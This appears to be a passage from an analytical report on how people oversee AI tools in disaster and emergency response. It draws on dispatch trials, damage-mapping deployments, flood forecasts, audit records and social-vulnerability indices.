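Each scenario had up to five steps. The first was to decide whether a tweet and its picture contained useful information about a disaster, and the second was to identify the kind of humanitarian need it concerned. The other three were to judge damage in pictures taken by people on the ground, by satellites and by drones. A correct answer added one point and a wrong one subtracted five. Anyone unsure could give up a point to see another example. In the software, a classifier gave each possible answer a confidence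 score, and a second program, trained by trial and error on the same point system, used those scores to make the choice.

The 61 human participants were 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and 12 "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief. The researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts, and 52 were Indian. Stakeholders were right 65.2% of the time, victims 65.8% and volunteers 61.3%. Experience in relief work gave no visible advantage, which suggests that the task did not measure what relief workers learn on the job.

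Part of the task was to match the researchers' labels. To simplify the answers, D'cruz and colleagues counted minor damage as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images. A relief worker who sensibly gave the same answer for minor damage in both kinds of image would have got one of them wrong. The software could learn these conventions from tens of thousands of labelled images, while the participants had a tutorial.

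The "structure" in the paper's title also accounts for less of the gap than the headline suggests. A simple benchmark that always took the classifier's highest-scoring answer was right 82% of the time. About three quarters of the software's lead over the participants therefore came from the classifier, and the structured decision process added the last six points. (It also made the results much steadier from one scenario to the next.)

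People asked for more data in about 10% of cases and the software never did. The researchers treat this as an advantage of the software, although a search team might prefer to wait for a second photograph. They also suggest that disaster fatigue made people less accurate as they completed more scenarios. The evidence for this is thin, because the stakeholder who completed the most scenarios did worse than the stakeholders' average, but the volunteer who completed the most did slightly better than the volunteers' average. Any decline could also be due to people getting tired of the web survey.

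In this study, nobody oversaw the software and the participants worked without its advice, so the comparison cannot show whether a person who checks the software does better than either the person or the software alone. The results give some reason to let software do the first sorting of large numbers of images, but no reason to let it decide whether to evacuate a street, because neither the people nor the software made decisions of that kind.

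*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Participants disagreed with incorrect AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues then gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high. Together with explanations, this improved the joint accuracy of people and AI.

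A fifteen-second delay is acceptable for most flood decisions but too long for an earthquake alert. Even with the extra time, participants accepted a third of the wrong predictions. The policy also works only if the software's confidence reliably indicates when it is likely to be wrong, so it does not work with an overconfident model.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A test with emergency professionals handling real calls provides stronger evidence. Between September 2018 and December 2019, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested an alert system at Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). The centre's nurses and paramedics have to recognise a cardiac arrest quickly from a caller's description, send the highest level of response and teach the caller to press on the patient's chest.

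The software transcribed each call and estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest second by second. When the probability passed a set threshold, a program randomly assigned the call to one of two equal groups. In one group, the dispatcher saw a conspicuous warning on the main screen. In the other, the system recorded the alert without showing it. Dispatchers could ignore a warning, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

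The researchers then used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to confirm which patients had had an arrest. Their main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests the software had flagged. They also compared the software with the dispatchers on all 169,049 calls it had processed.

| Who had to recognise the arrest | Arrests counted | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1,110 in all processed calls | 85.0% |
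| Dispatchers overall | 1,110 in all processed calls | 77.5% |
| Dispatchers without an alert | 336 that the software had flagged | 90.5% |
| Dispatchers with an alert | 318 that the software had flagged | 93.1% |

The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers, but showing them its alerts made no statistically significant difference to how many they recognised. Dispatchers with alerts did not recognise arrests any faster either, and they started resuscitation instructions in 64.8% of calls, against 61.9% without alerts. On average, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, while the other group did so 22 seconds after the hidden alert would have appeared. Most dispatchers seem to have handled the call much as they would have without the alert.

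Alerts may still be useful, because the trial was too small to detect a gain of three or four percentage points in recognition, which would save lives in a large city. The software mostly flagged cardiac arrests that dispatchers would have recognised without help. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the analysis, so even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points. On the published counts, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of about two points and a gain of about seven.

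The researchers mainly blame staff who did not follow the alerts, and say they should have trained the dispatchers more. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the tool did not explain its predictions. Dispatchers could see that the software had flagged a possible cardiac arrest, but not which words had triggered the alert, so they could check it only by continuing to question the caller. A careful overseer ought to do this, but whether those 20 seconds of questioning look like good judgement or disobedience depends on whether the alert was right.

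### Why staff may discount a good alert

Most of the alerts were wrong. This can happen even when the software is accurate, because cardiac arrests are rare among emergency calls. Suppose a centre receives 10,000 calls, 100 of them for cardiac arrests. The software flags 85% of the arrests (its sensitivity) and does not flag 97% of the other calls (its specificity), so it produces 85 correct alerts and 297 false ones.

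- True alerts: 85% of 100 arrests = 85
- False alerts: 3% of 9,900 other calls = 297
- Share of alerts that are right: 85 / (85 + 297) = 22%

Nearly four out of every five alerts a dispatcher sees would therefore be false. To make half of the alerts correct without losing sensitivity, the developers would have to cut the false alerts to 85 by raising the specificity from 97% to about 99.1%. In Copenhagen, arrests were rarer than in this example, at about seven in every 1,000 calls, and only 17.8% of the alerts were correct.

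Even the 22% overstates how often an alert helps. If the dispatchers would have recognised 77 of those 85 arrests themselves, only eight alerts would identify an arrest they would have missed, compared with 297 false alerts. A dispatcher who concludes from experience that alerts rarely help is therefore correct, but a patient could die if the dispatcher ignores one of those eight.

A similar estimate from the Copenhagen figures shows that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or 28 for each additional arrest. This would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances the city has and what happens to patients who wait longer. Like the evacuation threshold, it is a cost-loss decision for the service's managers to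 make in advance. They could then tell staff what share of alerts to expect to be false.

The calls date from 2018 and 2019, and speech recognition has improved much since then, so a current model would probably raise fewer false alerts. But floods are far rarer than cardiac arrests. If the river town floods on one night in 1,000 and its alert has the same sensitivity and specificity, only about one alert in 36 will precede a flood.

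### Which patient gets the ambulance

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, known as MADLAD, in which dispatchers in central Sweden used software to choose between patients. The trial ran in Uppsala from February 2021 to December 2024 and included the neighbouring region of Västmanland for the last six months. Together the two regions have about half a million people and at most 32 ambulances.

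The trial covered moments when at least two patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. A nurse had already judged that all of these patients needed an ambulance without lights and sirens. The dispatcher selected them on the screen. In a random half of the cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score and used red or orange to show whether the model's confidence was high or low. In the other half, the system calculated the scores but hid them. Either way, the dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses and could disregard the score.

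The researchers judged the choice using the National Early Warning Score, which ambulance crews could calculate from the patient's breathing, pulse and other vital signs on arrival. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or if the scores were equal. This measure was separate from the outcomes the model had learned to predict, so it provided an independent check on the model.

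Dispatchers with the risk score chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 situations, and those without it in 62.5% of 585. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Both groups still often chose wrongly, which may reflect how hard it is to judge illness by telephone.

These dispatchers followed the software much more often than Danish dispatchers appear to have done in Copenhagen. They sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score in 80.9% of situations when they could see the scores, compared with 54.0% when they could not. More comparisons landed in the group with the score than chance would normally produce, and the researchers suspect that dispatchers repeated comparisons when the software showed no score, in the hope of seeing one. The timing of the advice probably matters. A Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation, while a Swedish dispatcher asked for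 the score when choosing between patients and had to send the ambulance to one of them anyway.

The trial also gives a rare estimate of the effect of overrides. Spangler and colleagues calculate that 72.2% of choices would have been correct if dispatchers had always followed the score, compared with the actual 68.3%. Staff departed from the score in about 126 of the 660 situations, and following it every time would have produced about 26 more correct choices overall. Some overrides may still have been right for reasons that vital signs do not show, such as a nurse's worry about a patient who lives alone.

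The colour that showed the model's confidence did not help staff decide when to override the score. They followed the score in 81.7% of high-confidence cases and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, although it was right about the patient 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low. If staff had followed every high-confidence score and used their own judgement for the rest, the researchers estimate that 71.8% of choices would have been correct, almost as many as if they had always followed the score. That arrangement would keep people in charge of the doubtful cases with very little loss of accuracy. The colour alone did not lead staff to work this way, so a dispatch centre would have to train them in what the colours mean and check whether they act on them.

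These findings depend on a fragile main result. The researchers stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the trial for a doctoral thesis. The gain only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and they acknowledge that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could make it disappear. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, rate the trial's overall risk of bias as high, compared with a milder "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial. The estimates about overrides and confidence are even less reliable where the researchers devised the analysis after the trial had started. The score probably helped a little, for patients whose cases were not urgent.

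The Copenhagen system stored the time of every alert, whether or not the dispatcher heeded it, and the Swedish system stored every score, hidden or visible, alongside the ambulance log. An ombudsman or other forum could use these records to establish whether a dispatcher had seen the advice and to compare one override with hundreds of others. Dispatchers in the trials were not asked how responsible they felt, so nobody knows whether the drone result holds for professionals handling real patients.

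### Newer models in older kinds of test

Lee, Kim and Chang searched for research on AI in emergency medical dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. Of the 18 studies they included, only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials randomised real calls. Eleven of the others developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of these tested the model on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether its predicted risks were calibrated. The Norwegian research in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) also used past data.

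This research now includes large language models, but its method has changed little. In one of the 18 studies, GPT-4o Mini chose which of several ambulance requests should come first and agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, or 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous. OpenAI's newer models would very likely do better, but a higher score in written scenarios would not show whether dispatchers notice the remaining mistakes. Testing that requires giving dispatchers the model's advice and recording what they do.

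Overall accuracy can also hide the mistakes that an overseer most needs to catch. In another study in the review, a model classified 60.8% of patients correctly, against 47.6% for call-centre specialists. It assigned too much help less often than the specialists did, but too little slightly more often, in 8.1% of cases against 6.7%. A supervisor who knew only that the model was more accurate would not think to look for patients it had ranked too low.

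Looking for the software's errors may not be enough to catch them. When Blomberg's group later examined the cardiac arrests that the Copenhagen software had missed, the common causes included misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who reported normal breathing, and language barriers. The dispatcher hears the same call, so a person and a machine will often fail on the same cases. Human oversight works best when the overseer has information that the software lacks, such as a reading from a second gauge, a neighbour's phone call or a report from a paramedic at the door.

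### When every line is ringing

None of these designs reproduces a large disaster, and some of their results could reverse in one. The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common cardiac arrests are among the calls. Suppose a heatwave raises the number of arrests from 100 to 500 in every 10,000 calls. The same software would then give 425 true alerts and 285 false ones, so 60% would be correct. Dispatchers who had learned over years to discount the alerts would still be discounting them when they had become worth following. In a flood, many callers might instead be reporting water in their cellars. With only 20 arrests in 10,000 calls, about 5% of the alerts would be correct, and staff would have even less time to check them.

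The software may also be unavailable when the centre needs it. In Copenhagen it processed only about three quarters of the calls during ordinary service because the servers were too small. The Swedish dispatchers left out situations in which a patient's location or circumstances at the scene decided who should get the ambulance. After a flood, blocked roads would make this true of a large share of cases. The dispatchers also compared only about two patients at a time, and the region normally kept an ambulance in reserve for the most urgent calls, whereas a disaster can leave hundreds of people waiting with no ambulance in reserve.

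A dispatcher's mistake usually affects one patient and doesn't carry over to the next call, but a flood model that underestimates a river gives every low-lying street the same wrong forecast at once. Overrides that slightly lower accuracy in ordinary cases could still be worthwhile if they occasionally prevent a failure of that size. The Swedish trial measured the loss of accuracy from overrides in routine calls. It was not designed to measure whether they prevent rare, large failures, and no trial of routine calls could easily do so.

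Exercises could come closer to real conditions. The river town could replay past storms to its duty officers at night, on the real screen, and plant faults such as a stuck gauge or an outdated map. It would compare the software alone, officers alone and officers with the software, as in the Copenhagen design, and record how many faults the officers caught, how many correct alerts they cancelled and how long they took. Afterwards it could ask the officers who they thought was responsible for the failures, as Faas and colleagues did. Ideally, some rounds would include a failure that the officer could have prevented.

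One town would struggle to run enough of these exercises. If its officers caught all ten of ten planted faults, they could still be missing as many as about one fault in four. If they caught thirty out of thirty, that upper limit would fall to just under one in ten. A town planting three faults a year would need a decade to reach thirty, and by then it would probably have different officers and software. Ten towns with the same system could pool their exercises and reach thirty within a year.

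## Reports from systems used in real disasters

Exercises test overseers only on faults that someone thought to plant, but real disasters also produce faults that nobody anticipated. A few development teams have published accounts of how their software performed in a real disaster. These accounts describe what the overseers did, what they wrote down and who could check it afterwards, but they rarely include a comparison group, so they usually cannot show how much the overseers improved the results.

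### Drone pictures after two hurricanes

After a hurricane, drone teams may deliver 47 to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than specialists can examine in time. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, describe software that grades the damage to each building from these images. A Florida state task force flew the drones after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, and the researchers, at Texas A&M University, ran the software remotely. They know of no earlier use of such a system in a real disaster response.

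Mapping software first joins the pictures into one large map. The model then assigns a damage class to every pixel. It adds up the pixels inside each building's outline, which comes from an existing database, to choose one of five classes for the building. The model processed 222 buildings in Suwannee County after Debby and 193 in Lafayette and Taylor counties after Helene. All 415 took about 18 minutes, or 2.6 seconds each.

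The researchers had tested the model on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in its training data. It achieved a macro F1 score of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. An F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true cases that it finds, and "macro" means that each damage class counts equally, however rare. The score means that mistakes were common in at least some classes, but not that the model labelled 55% of the buildings correctly. The researchers published no comparable score for Debby and Helene.

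Researchers inspected every output before it went to emergency managers, and they withheld at least one. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning*, explain that the field team had shrunk a map of Dekle Beach to send it over a weak connection. Each pixel covered about 25 centimetres of ground, compared with less than 2 centimetres on another Helene map, and the researchers judged the results invalid. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution map, 82.6% of the labels were different. Correcting building outlines that did not line up with the houses changed 39.1% of the labels. These percentages match 38 and 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines the team corrected.

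Withholding the map therefore looks like a good decision, although the researchers do not report checking either set of labels on the ground. The headline figure of 415 buildings probably includes those on the withheld map, because the reported volume of Helene pictures includes the shrunken Dekle Beach file. Managers probably received results for 369 buildings at most.

Those results arrived slowly because it took about a day in every case to get the pictures from the field to the model, so the 18 minutes of computing seems less important. Someone carried one Helene map to the managers by hand, and the model could not process it until the drone teams had left. The first results came as files for specialist mapping software, but the operations centre had only one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded. After Debby, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which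 managers could open on any computer.

Manzini, Perali and Murphy argue that every disaster produces data unlike a model's training data, which may make the model behave unpredictably, and that technical remedies are unfinished. They conclude that human oversight is "the only practical safeguard" in the near term. This is a good argument for having someone inspect the output, but "only" is too strong. A computer can measure the fault in the withheld map, and a simple program could reject any image much coarser than the training data. A person is more useful for catching faults that nobody has anticipated.

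The papers also don't report how many labels the inspectors corrected or how many mistakes they missed, so their success rate can't be calculated, although they did catch one bad map. The inspectors had also built the system, and they call relying on them unsustainable because they may not be available next time. They have since trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies. Of the 21 who completed a survey, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season and eleven said "maybe". Only one question from the practitioners was about the model's evaluation, since most wanted to know whether the results would fit the files and procedures they already used. Future overseers may therefore know less about how the model fails than the people who caught the Dekle Beach map.

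### Damage maps that outsiders can check

*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft software for analysing satellite pictures. The software and its predecessors have supported the response to 31 disasters since 2023. In its main method, an analyst marks some damaged and intact buildings on a new picture, and the software trains a small model on that picture alone to map the damage. The analyst can then label a separate sample of buildings to estimate how often the map is wrong.

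After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in the image of Black River. The map marked them as unknown so that relief planners would not mistake them for undamaged. Among the buildings large enough to assess, the team estimated that 31,000 were damaged (95% confidence interval 26,000 to 37,000). In a sample labelled by people, the map flagged 96% of the damaged buildings, and 82% of the buildings it flagged were damaged. But the labellers also worked from overhead images, so they would probably have missed the same damage as the model where rooms had collapsed beneath an intact roof.

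Robinson and colleagues acknowledge a much worse result from outside researchers, who compared the team's map of the 2023 earthquake in Turkey with the actual condition of health facilities. The map had flagged only 43% of the damaged facilities, although it had correctly passed 94% of the undamaged ones. An agency that visited only the flagged facilities would have missed more than half of the damaged ones. One cause is that the software does not count rubble outside a building's outline as damage to that building. A similar map from a Google model agreed only modestly with Microsoft's, with a kappa score of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

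Microsoft's laboratory releases its damage maps openly, so outsiders can run such checks without access to the model. This is an advantage over the drone deployment, where only the developers reported inspecting the output. Robinson and colleagues name several of the aid organisations that received maps but do not report what any of them did differently as a result.

Larger maps make inspection harder. *How governments and organizations are leveraging Google's AI breakthroughs for crisis resilience* (Matias, 2026) reports that the UN Satellite Centre has used a tool developed with Google in 11 responses. After Hurricane Melissa, the tool gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings. One person checking each building for 30 seconds would need about 3,200 hours, so overseers can only check samples at that scale.

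### Climate RADAR and the fear of blame

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) presents Climate RADAR, which recommends what to do next, a decision that damage maps leave to the agency. The system combines weather and river data with information about who is exposed and vulnerable to produce a risk score. A language model then writes advice for residents, volunteers and municipal staff. Lim tested the system on flash floods and heatwaves in simulations, in a study with 52 participants and in a pilot in one unnamed municipality.

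In interviews, municipal staff asked who would be responsible if the AI gave a wrong recommendation. In response, the pilot system logged every recommendation with the time, the model version and the data sources. Lim reports that this increased trust among staff, who gave an average rating of 4.4 out of 5.

The rating is hard to interpret because Lim does not say how many staff answered or what their rating was before the log existed. The main results include an almost identical score of 4.41 for the 52 study participants, up from 3.38 with conventional tools. The staff rating and the 4.41 may come from the same people.

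The log doesn't really answer the staff's question either. A clerk who followed bad advice can use it to prove what the software recommended, but an inquiry can use the same entry to ask why she followed it. The municipality would have to set separate rules on who is responsible.

Even a solid score of 4.4 would not show that staff catch errors. Two offices could give the software the same rating, but if an examiner planted ten wrong recommendations in each, one office might stop nine and the other only one. Staff may trust software that they check carefully, or they may trust it because it has never visibly failed. If trust leads them to check less, a higher score could even go with worse oversight.

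Lim's design includes a more useful test, which introduces faults such as late data and unsafe instructions and records when the system hands a decision to a person, but Lim gives no results for it. The number of planted faults that staff stopped would be better evidence than the trust score, especially since the software seems to be persuasive. In the pilot and controlled study combined, the share of people who took the recommended action within the time limit rose from 41.9% to 79.4%. This helps when the advice is right, but more people would also follow a wrong recommendation.

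The design limits how far a mistake can spread. A person must approve citywide sirens and the opening of shelters, and the system stores the reasons. Other messages can go out automatically, but to no more than 20% of the people at risk in the first two minutes. In the river town, 2,400 of the 3,000 residents on the low ground would have to wait at least that long. The delay may be reasonable because it gives people a chance to stop a false alarm, but somebody has to decide who is warned first, and the council should approve that rule before a flood.

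### A private forecast beside an official warning

Google publishes flood forecasts publicly, whether or not a local agency has asked for them. Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, say that the company forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries. According to Matias, Google can also show official alerts from authorities in more than 90 countries in its search engine, maps and phone notifications. When earthquakes hit Venezuela in June 2026, Google sent its own alerts to millions of people, using phones as detectors. A resident may therefore get warnings from both the government and Google on the same screen.

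Independent tests of the flood forecasts are less encouraging than the company's account. In *When are AI models ready for deployment?* (2026), Li, Razavi and colleagues, who include staff of two Canadian provincial forecasting services, re-examined the first version of Google's global model at 5,065 river gauges. Google's researchers had counted a hit when the model and the river each passed their own flood level within two days of each other. Li and colleagues counted a hit only when both passed the river's real flood level on the same day.

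For 10-year floods, which a river reaches on average once in ten years, the stricter test raised the share of floods that the model missed from 66% to 94%, and the share of its warnings that were false from 68% to 93%. These figures are for same-day estimates, so forecasts made several days ahead would normally do worse. The model still did better than GloFAS, a public global forecasting system.

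Which test is fairer depends on how people use the forecast. Suppose a river floods at 500 cubic metres a second and the model always runs a fifth too low, so its own flood level is 400. If the model predicts 420 and the river reaches 525, Google's test counts a hit because 420 is above 400, and a warning tied to the model's own level would have gone out. The stricter test counts a miss because 420 is below 500, and an engineer who took 420 as the real flow would have thought the embankment was safe. An error of one day also matters less on a large, slow river than on a small one. The stricter figures are therefore probably too harsh for some uses, but even by Google's test the model missed about two thirds of the 10-year floods.

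Google has since replaced that version. Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, report in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* that the new version predicts river flow six days ahead about as reliably as the old one estimated the current day's flow. Where there are no gauges to learn from, the gain is one day. They measured reliability across all days, most of them ordinary, so their results do not show how many floods the new version catches.

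A local agency needs forecasts tested on its own rivers. *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub* (Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems in Mali, where the Red Cross releases early aid when readings from upstream gauges pass a set threshold. The two systems showed similar skill in areas that flood often, and both might give more notice than the gauges, which give less than four days. Poor records of past flood damage limited the test. On this evidence, a Malian official could reasonably choose either system, even though Google's did better in the global comparison.

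Better private forecasts may weaken the state's exclusive authority over evacuations, as Kishore expects, but they would not give that authority to a company. In its July 2026 speech *AI in Disaster Resilience*, the WMO, the UN's weather agency, argued that AI should strengthen national weather services, not replace them, partly because these services remain accountable to the communities they serve. Zlydenko and Cohen list the need for professional hydrologists to interpret complex model data among the obstacles to wider flash-flood warnings, and it is a serious one in a country with few hydrologists. But a hydrologist may also notice when a forecast makes no sense, and a council can ask her to explain her judgment.

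Suppose Google's service shows the river town in danger on Thursday, while the regional flood centre expects the river to stay within its banks. Google can publish its forecast, but only the mayor can order an evacuation. If the mayor waits and the town floods, the council can question both the mayor and the regional forecaster. Google, unlike the town's vendor, has no contract with the town, so the council can only invite it to explain its forecast. If residents leave because of the forecast on their phones and no flood comes, there may be no official decision to review.

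The town could agree a rule for this beforehand. The official forecast would take priority, but the regional centre would have to reply within an hour, with reasons, to any serious private warning that contradicted it. The mayor would answer for the decision and the centre for its reply, and neither could later claim not to have seen the private forecast.

National services can also make the private model part of the official system. Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* describes the release of the model's code, which lets these services refine the model with their own data while keeping control of those data. Matias reports that in a pilot with services in Czechia, Nigeria, Uruguay and Vietnam, local river data significantly improved forecasts for places without gauges. A national service that ran the model itself would be accountable for the forecasts, regardless of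 who wrote the code.

### Six things to keep on file

Months after a flood, a reviewer has to work out whether the data, the model or a person went wrong. At Dekle Beach, the same model gave most of the buildings different labels because the image had changed, so the record needs the inputs, including their quality and age. It also needs the model version, since Google's old and new models may give different forecasts for the same river. With the inputs and version, a reviewer can run the model again. The new result may still differ from what the officer saw that night, so the record also needs the original output. It should include the output's uncertainty, because a mayor who saw "60%" had more information than one who saw "flood likely".

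Those four items describe the software's part. The record also needs to include what the person did and when, even if she did nothing, and her reason. This is because otherwise an officer who checked the second gauge and then let a false alarm go out would look the same as one who slept through it.

The published accounts of the four systems show how much of this each one kept.

| Item | Drone software | HASTE | Climate RADAR | Google's flood forecasts |
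|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Pictures, including both versions of the Dekle Beach map | Pictures and building outlines | Data sources for each recommendation | Public archive of past weather data |
| Model version | One named model, but no version log mentioned | The model trained for each picture | Yes, for each recommendation | Public version numbers, but no link to each live forecast mentioned |
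| Output | Maps, spreadsheets and PDFs | Damage maps, mostly public | Every recommendation | Public archive of simulations and re-run forecasts |
| Uncertainty | Confidence scores for damage classes | Ranges for totals, and "unknown" marks | In the design, but no pilot records published | The model calculates it, but it is unclear what the archive keeps |
| Human action | Inspection of all outputs and one withheld map, but no count of corrections | Analysts' labels, but not the agencies' decisions | Approval of sirens and shelters in the design, but no pilot records published | Left to the agencies that use the forecasts |
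| Reason | Only for the withheld map | None mentioned | For sirens and shelters in the design, but no pilot records published | Left to the agencies that use the forecasts |

The records contain the least about what people did and why, which a forum needs most to judge an official. Software can save the other four items automatically, but someone has to type a reason, and the automatic logs that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems would not include one. A re-run forecast in Google's archive shows what a model would have predicted on a past date, which may not be what people saw on their phones that day.

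A log of recommendations can also leave out streets that flooded without warning, because software that misses a flood may recommend nothing. The river town should therefore save every forecast, including those below the trigger, and record any calls from residents who reported water. One forecast every fifteen minutes comes to 35,040 entries a year, few enough for the town to send a copy to its auditor every night. The auditor could then detect any changes the town or vendor made to the record after a flood.

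## Studies of who is left out and who is consulted

An auditor can use a complete log to reconstruct what the duty officer saw, but the log doesn't show households that were never in the data. To find them, researchers have to compare the software's description of a place with the place itself, or at least with a description produced by another method.

### Two rankings of the same communes

Before a disaster, governments and aid organisations often use an index of social vulnerability to decide which districts get money first. The index turns figures on matters such as displacement, health and access to water into one score for each district. *Comparing hierarchical and inductive methods reveals fundamental differences in social vulnerability rankings* (Savelberg, Casali and colleagues, 2025) calculated two widely used indices for the 351 communes of Burkina Faso from the same 22 indicators,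 so any difference between the rankings came from the method.

INFORM, which the European Commission's research centre developed, starts from a theory of what makes people vulnerable. Anyone with a calculator can follow its steps. Researchers group the indicators, put them on a common scale, and average them within each group and then across groups. Finally, they average a score for vulnerability with a score for lack of coping capacity.

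The other index, SoVI, takes its weights from statistical patterns in the data, so nobody has to say what harms people most. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, finds indicators that tend to rise and fall together and merges them into "components". In Burkina Faso, 15 components captured 90% of the variation between communes. Researchers decide whether each component makes a commune more or less vulnerable, then add up the weighted scores.

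The choice of weights can change which commune ranks as worse off. In an invented example where 10 is the worst score, commune A scores 9 for displacement and 2 for poor services, and commune B scores 4 and 8. With equal weights, B ranks as worse off, by 6 to 5.5. If displacement counts for 60%, A ranks as worse off, by 6.2 to 5.6.

In the real comparison, SoVI's ten most vulnerable communes were mostly in three regions, and many of the communes it ranked high had large displaced populations and a history of conflict, malnutrition and climate hazards. INFORM's ten were spread across the country, and inequality and dependence on aid contributed more to high rankings. Savelberg and colleagues report that 75% of the communes ranked more than 100 places apart on the two lists. A commune among INFORM's 20 most vulnerable could be in SoVI's least vulnerable group, though they do not say how many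 communes went from one extreme to the other.

The 75% figure is strange. Shuffling the 351 communes at random would move about 51% of them more than 100 places, and reversing the list would move 71%. Either the two methods rank the communes in nearly opposite order or the calculation contains a mistake, and outsiders would have to ask the researchers for the data to find out which. Even 51% would be bad, because two unrelated rankings would differ by that much.

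Savelberg and colleagues say they have no "ground truth" for deciding between the methods. Nobody can measure vulnerability directly, and deaths in a flood depend on where the rain fell as well as on who was vulnerable. Both methods also let a strength cancel out a weakness, so a commune with many televisions can look better able to absorb displaced families, which the researchers doubt. An official who adopts either index is partly deciding whether displacement or long-standing inequality should count for more. UNDP's *Digital Social Vulnerability Index 2023* (2025), which uses machine learning to rank communities in the same country, is another option. As with an evacuation threshold, people whom the public can question should choose the index.

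### Scoring a ranking against later floods

A lack of ground truth can become an excuse for never testing an index. The EU publishes a Local Vulnerability Index, built from 49 components, to compare districts before disasters. In *Ranking the wrong places*, Blando (2026) tested it against floods in Italy. For each of eleven starting dates from 2010 to 2020, he calculated how much of the flood damage recorded afterwards was in the ten provinces that the index ranked most vulnerable. Their average share was 15.9%, compared with 20.2% for ten provinces drawn at random and 43.9% for the top ten on Italy's public flood hazard map.

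The map did less well at predicting which provinces lose more, relative to their local economies, when the same flood hits several. Its correlation with later losses was 0.29 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match), compared with 0.03 for the published index and 0.42 for the index's components after Blando reweighted them using past losses. The map has some benefit of hindsight because he used the 2021 edition throughout, and both the map and the reweighted components work less well in the rest of Europe. Still, the published index is a poor guide to where flood walls should go, because it is worse than random selection at finding future damage.

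A council that states precisely what an index should predict can use past events to rule out indexes that predict it poorly. It still has to choose a measure to test them against, and Blando uses recorded losses in euros. A family that loses everything it owns may add €2,000 to that total, while one flooded showroom adds €200,000. The loss register is also incomplete, with an entry in only 22.5% of the cases where satellites detected floodwater in a province.

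Public funding was also out of proportion to the damage. The ten provinces that suffered 66% of the damage recorded after 2014 had received 8.5% of the prevention funding, though they had 13.2% of the residents. Most of the money went to large territories where floodwater originates, but Blando does not show that the index determined this. Some of that spending may be sensible, since a wall upstream can protect a town below. Residents of the ten provinces could reasonably ask for that explanation.

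### The damaged house in an intact street

Whether an earthquake has damaged a particular house is easier to check, because someone can go and look. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, took nine models that map damage from satellite images and tested them on buildings that differed from their neighbours. Each model missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones, a weakness that overall scores hide.

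To find out why, the researchers digitally moved intact buildings into damaged surroundings without altering the buildings themselves. In disasters other than floods, the models then labelled 73–87% of these buildings damaged, which shows that they were relying on the surroundings as well as the building. Floods are an exception because the standard damage scale counts water around a building as damage, so the surroundings are legitimate evidence.

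A buyer would not notice this from the usual accuracy figure. Only 704 of the 53,850 buildings in the main test set were isolated damaged ones, so a model could miss every one of them and lose just 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. But in İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the 2023 earthquakes, 75 of the 176 damaged or destroyed buildings in the researchers' sample had mostly intact neighbours. Guo and colleagues built an add-on that cut errors on buildings unlike their neighbours by only 8–18%.

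Errors can also come from the data, and a better model may not be able to fix them. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) describes tests with free European satellite images, in which each pixel covers 10 metres of ground. The software did well on wildfires, floods and tsunamis but found none of the damage from an earthquake in Mexico, which had hit small, scattered buildings in a dense city. Human interpreters could not see the damage in those images either, so having a person check the software's work against them would not have revealed it.

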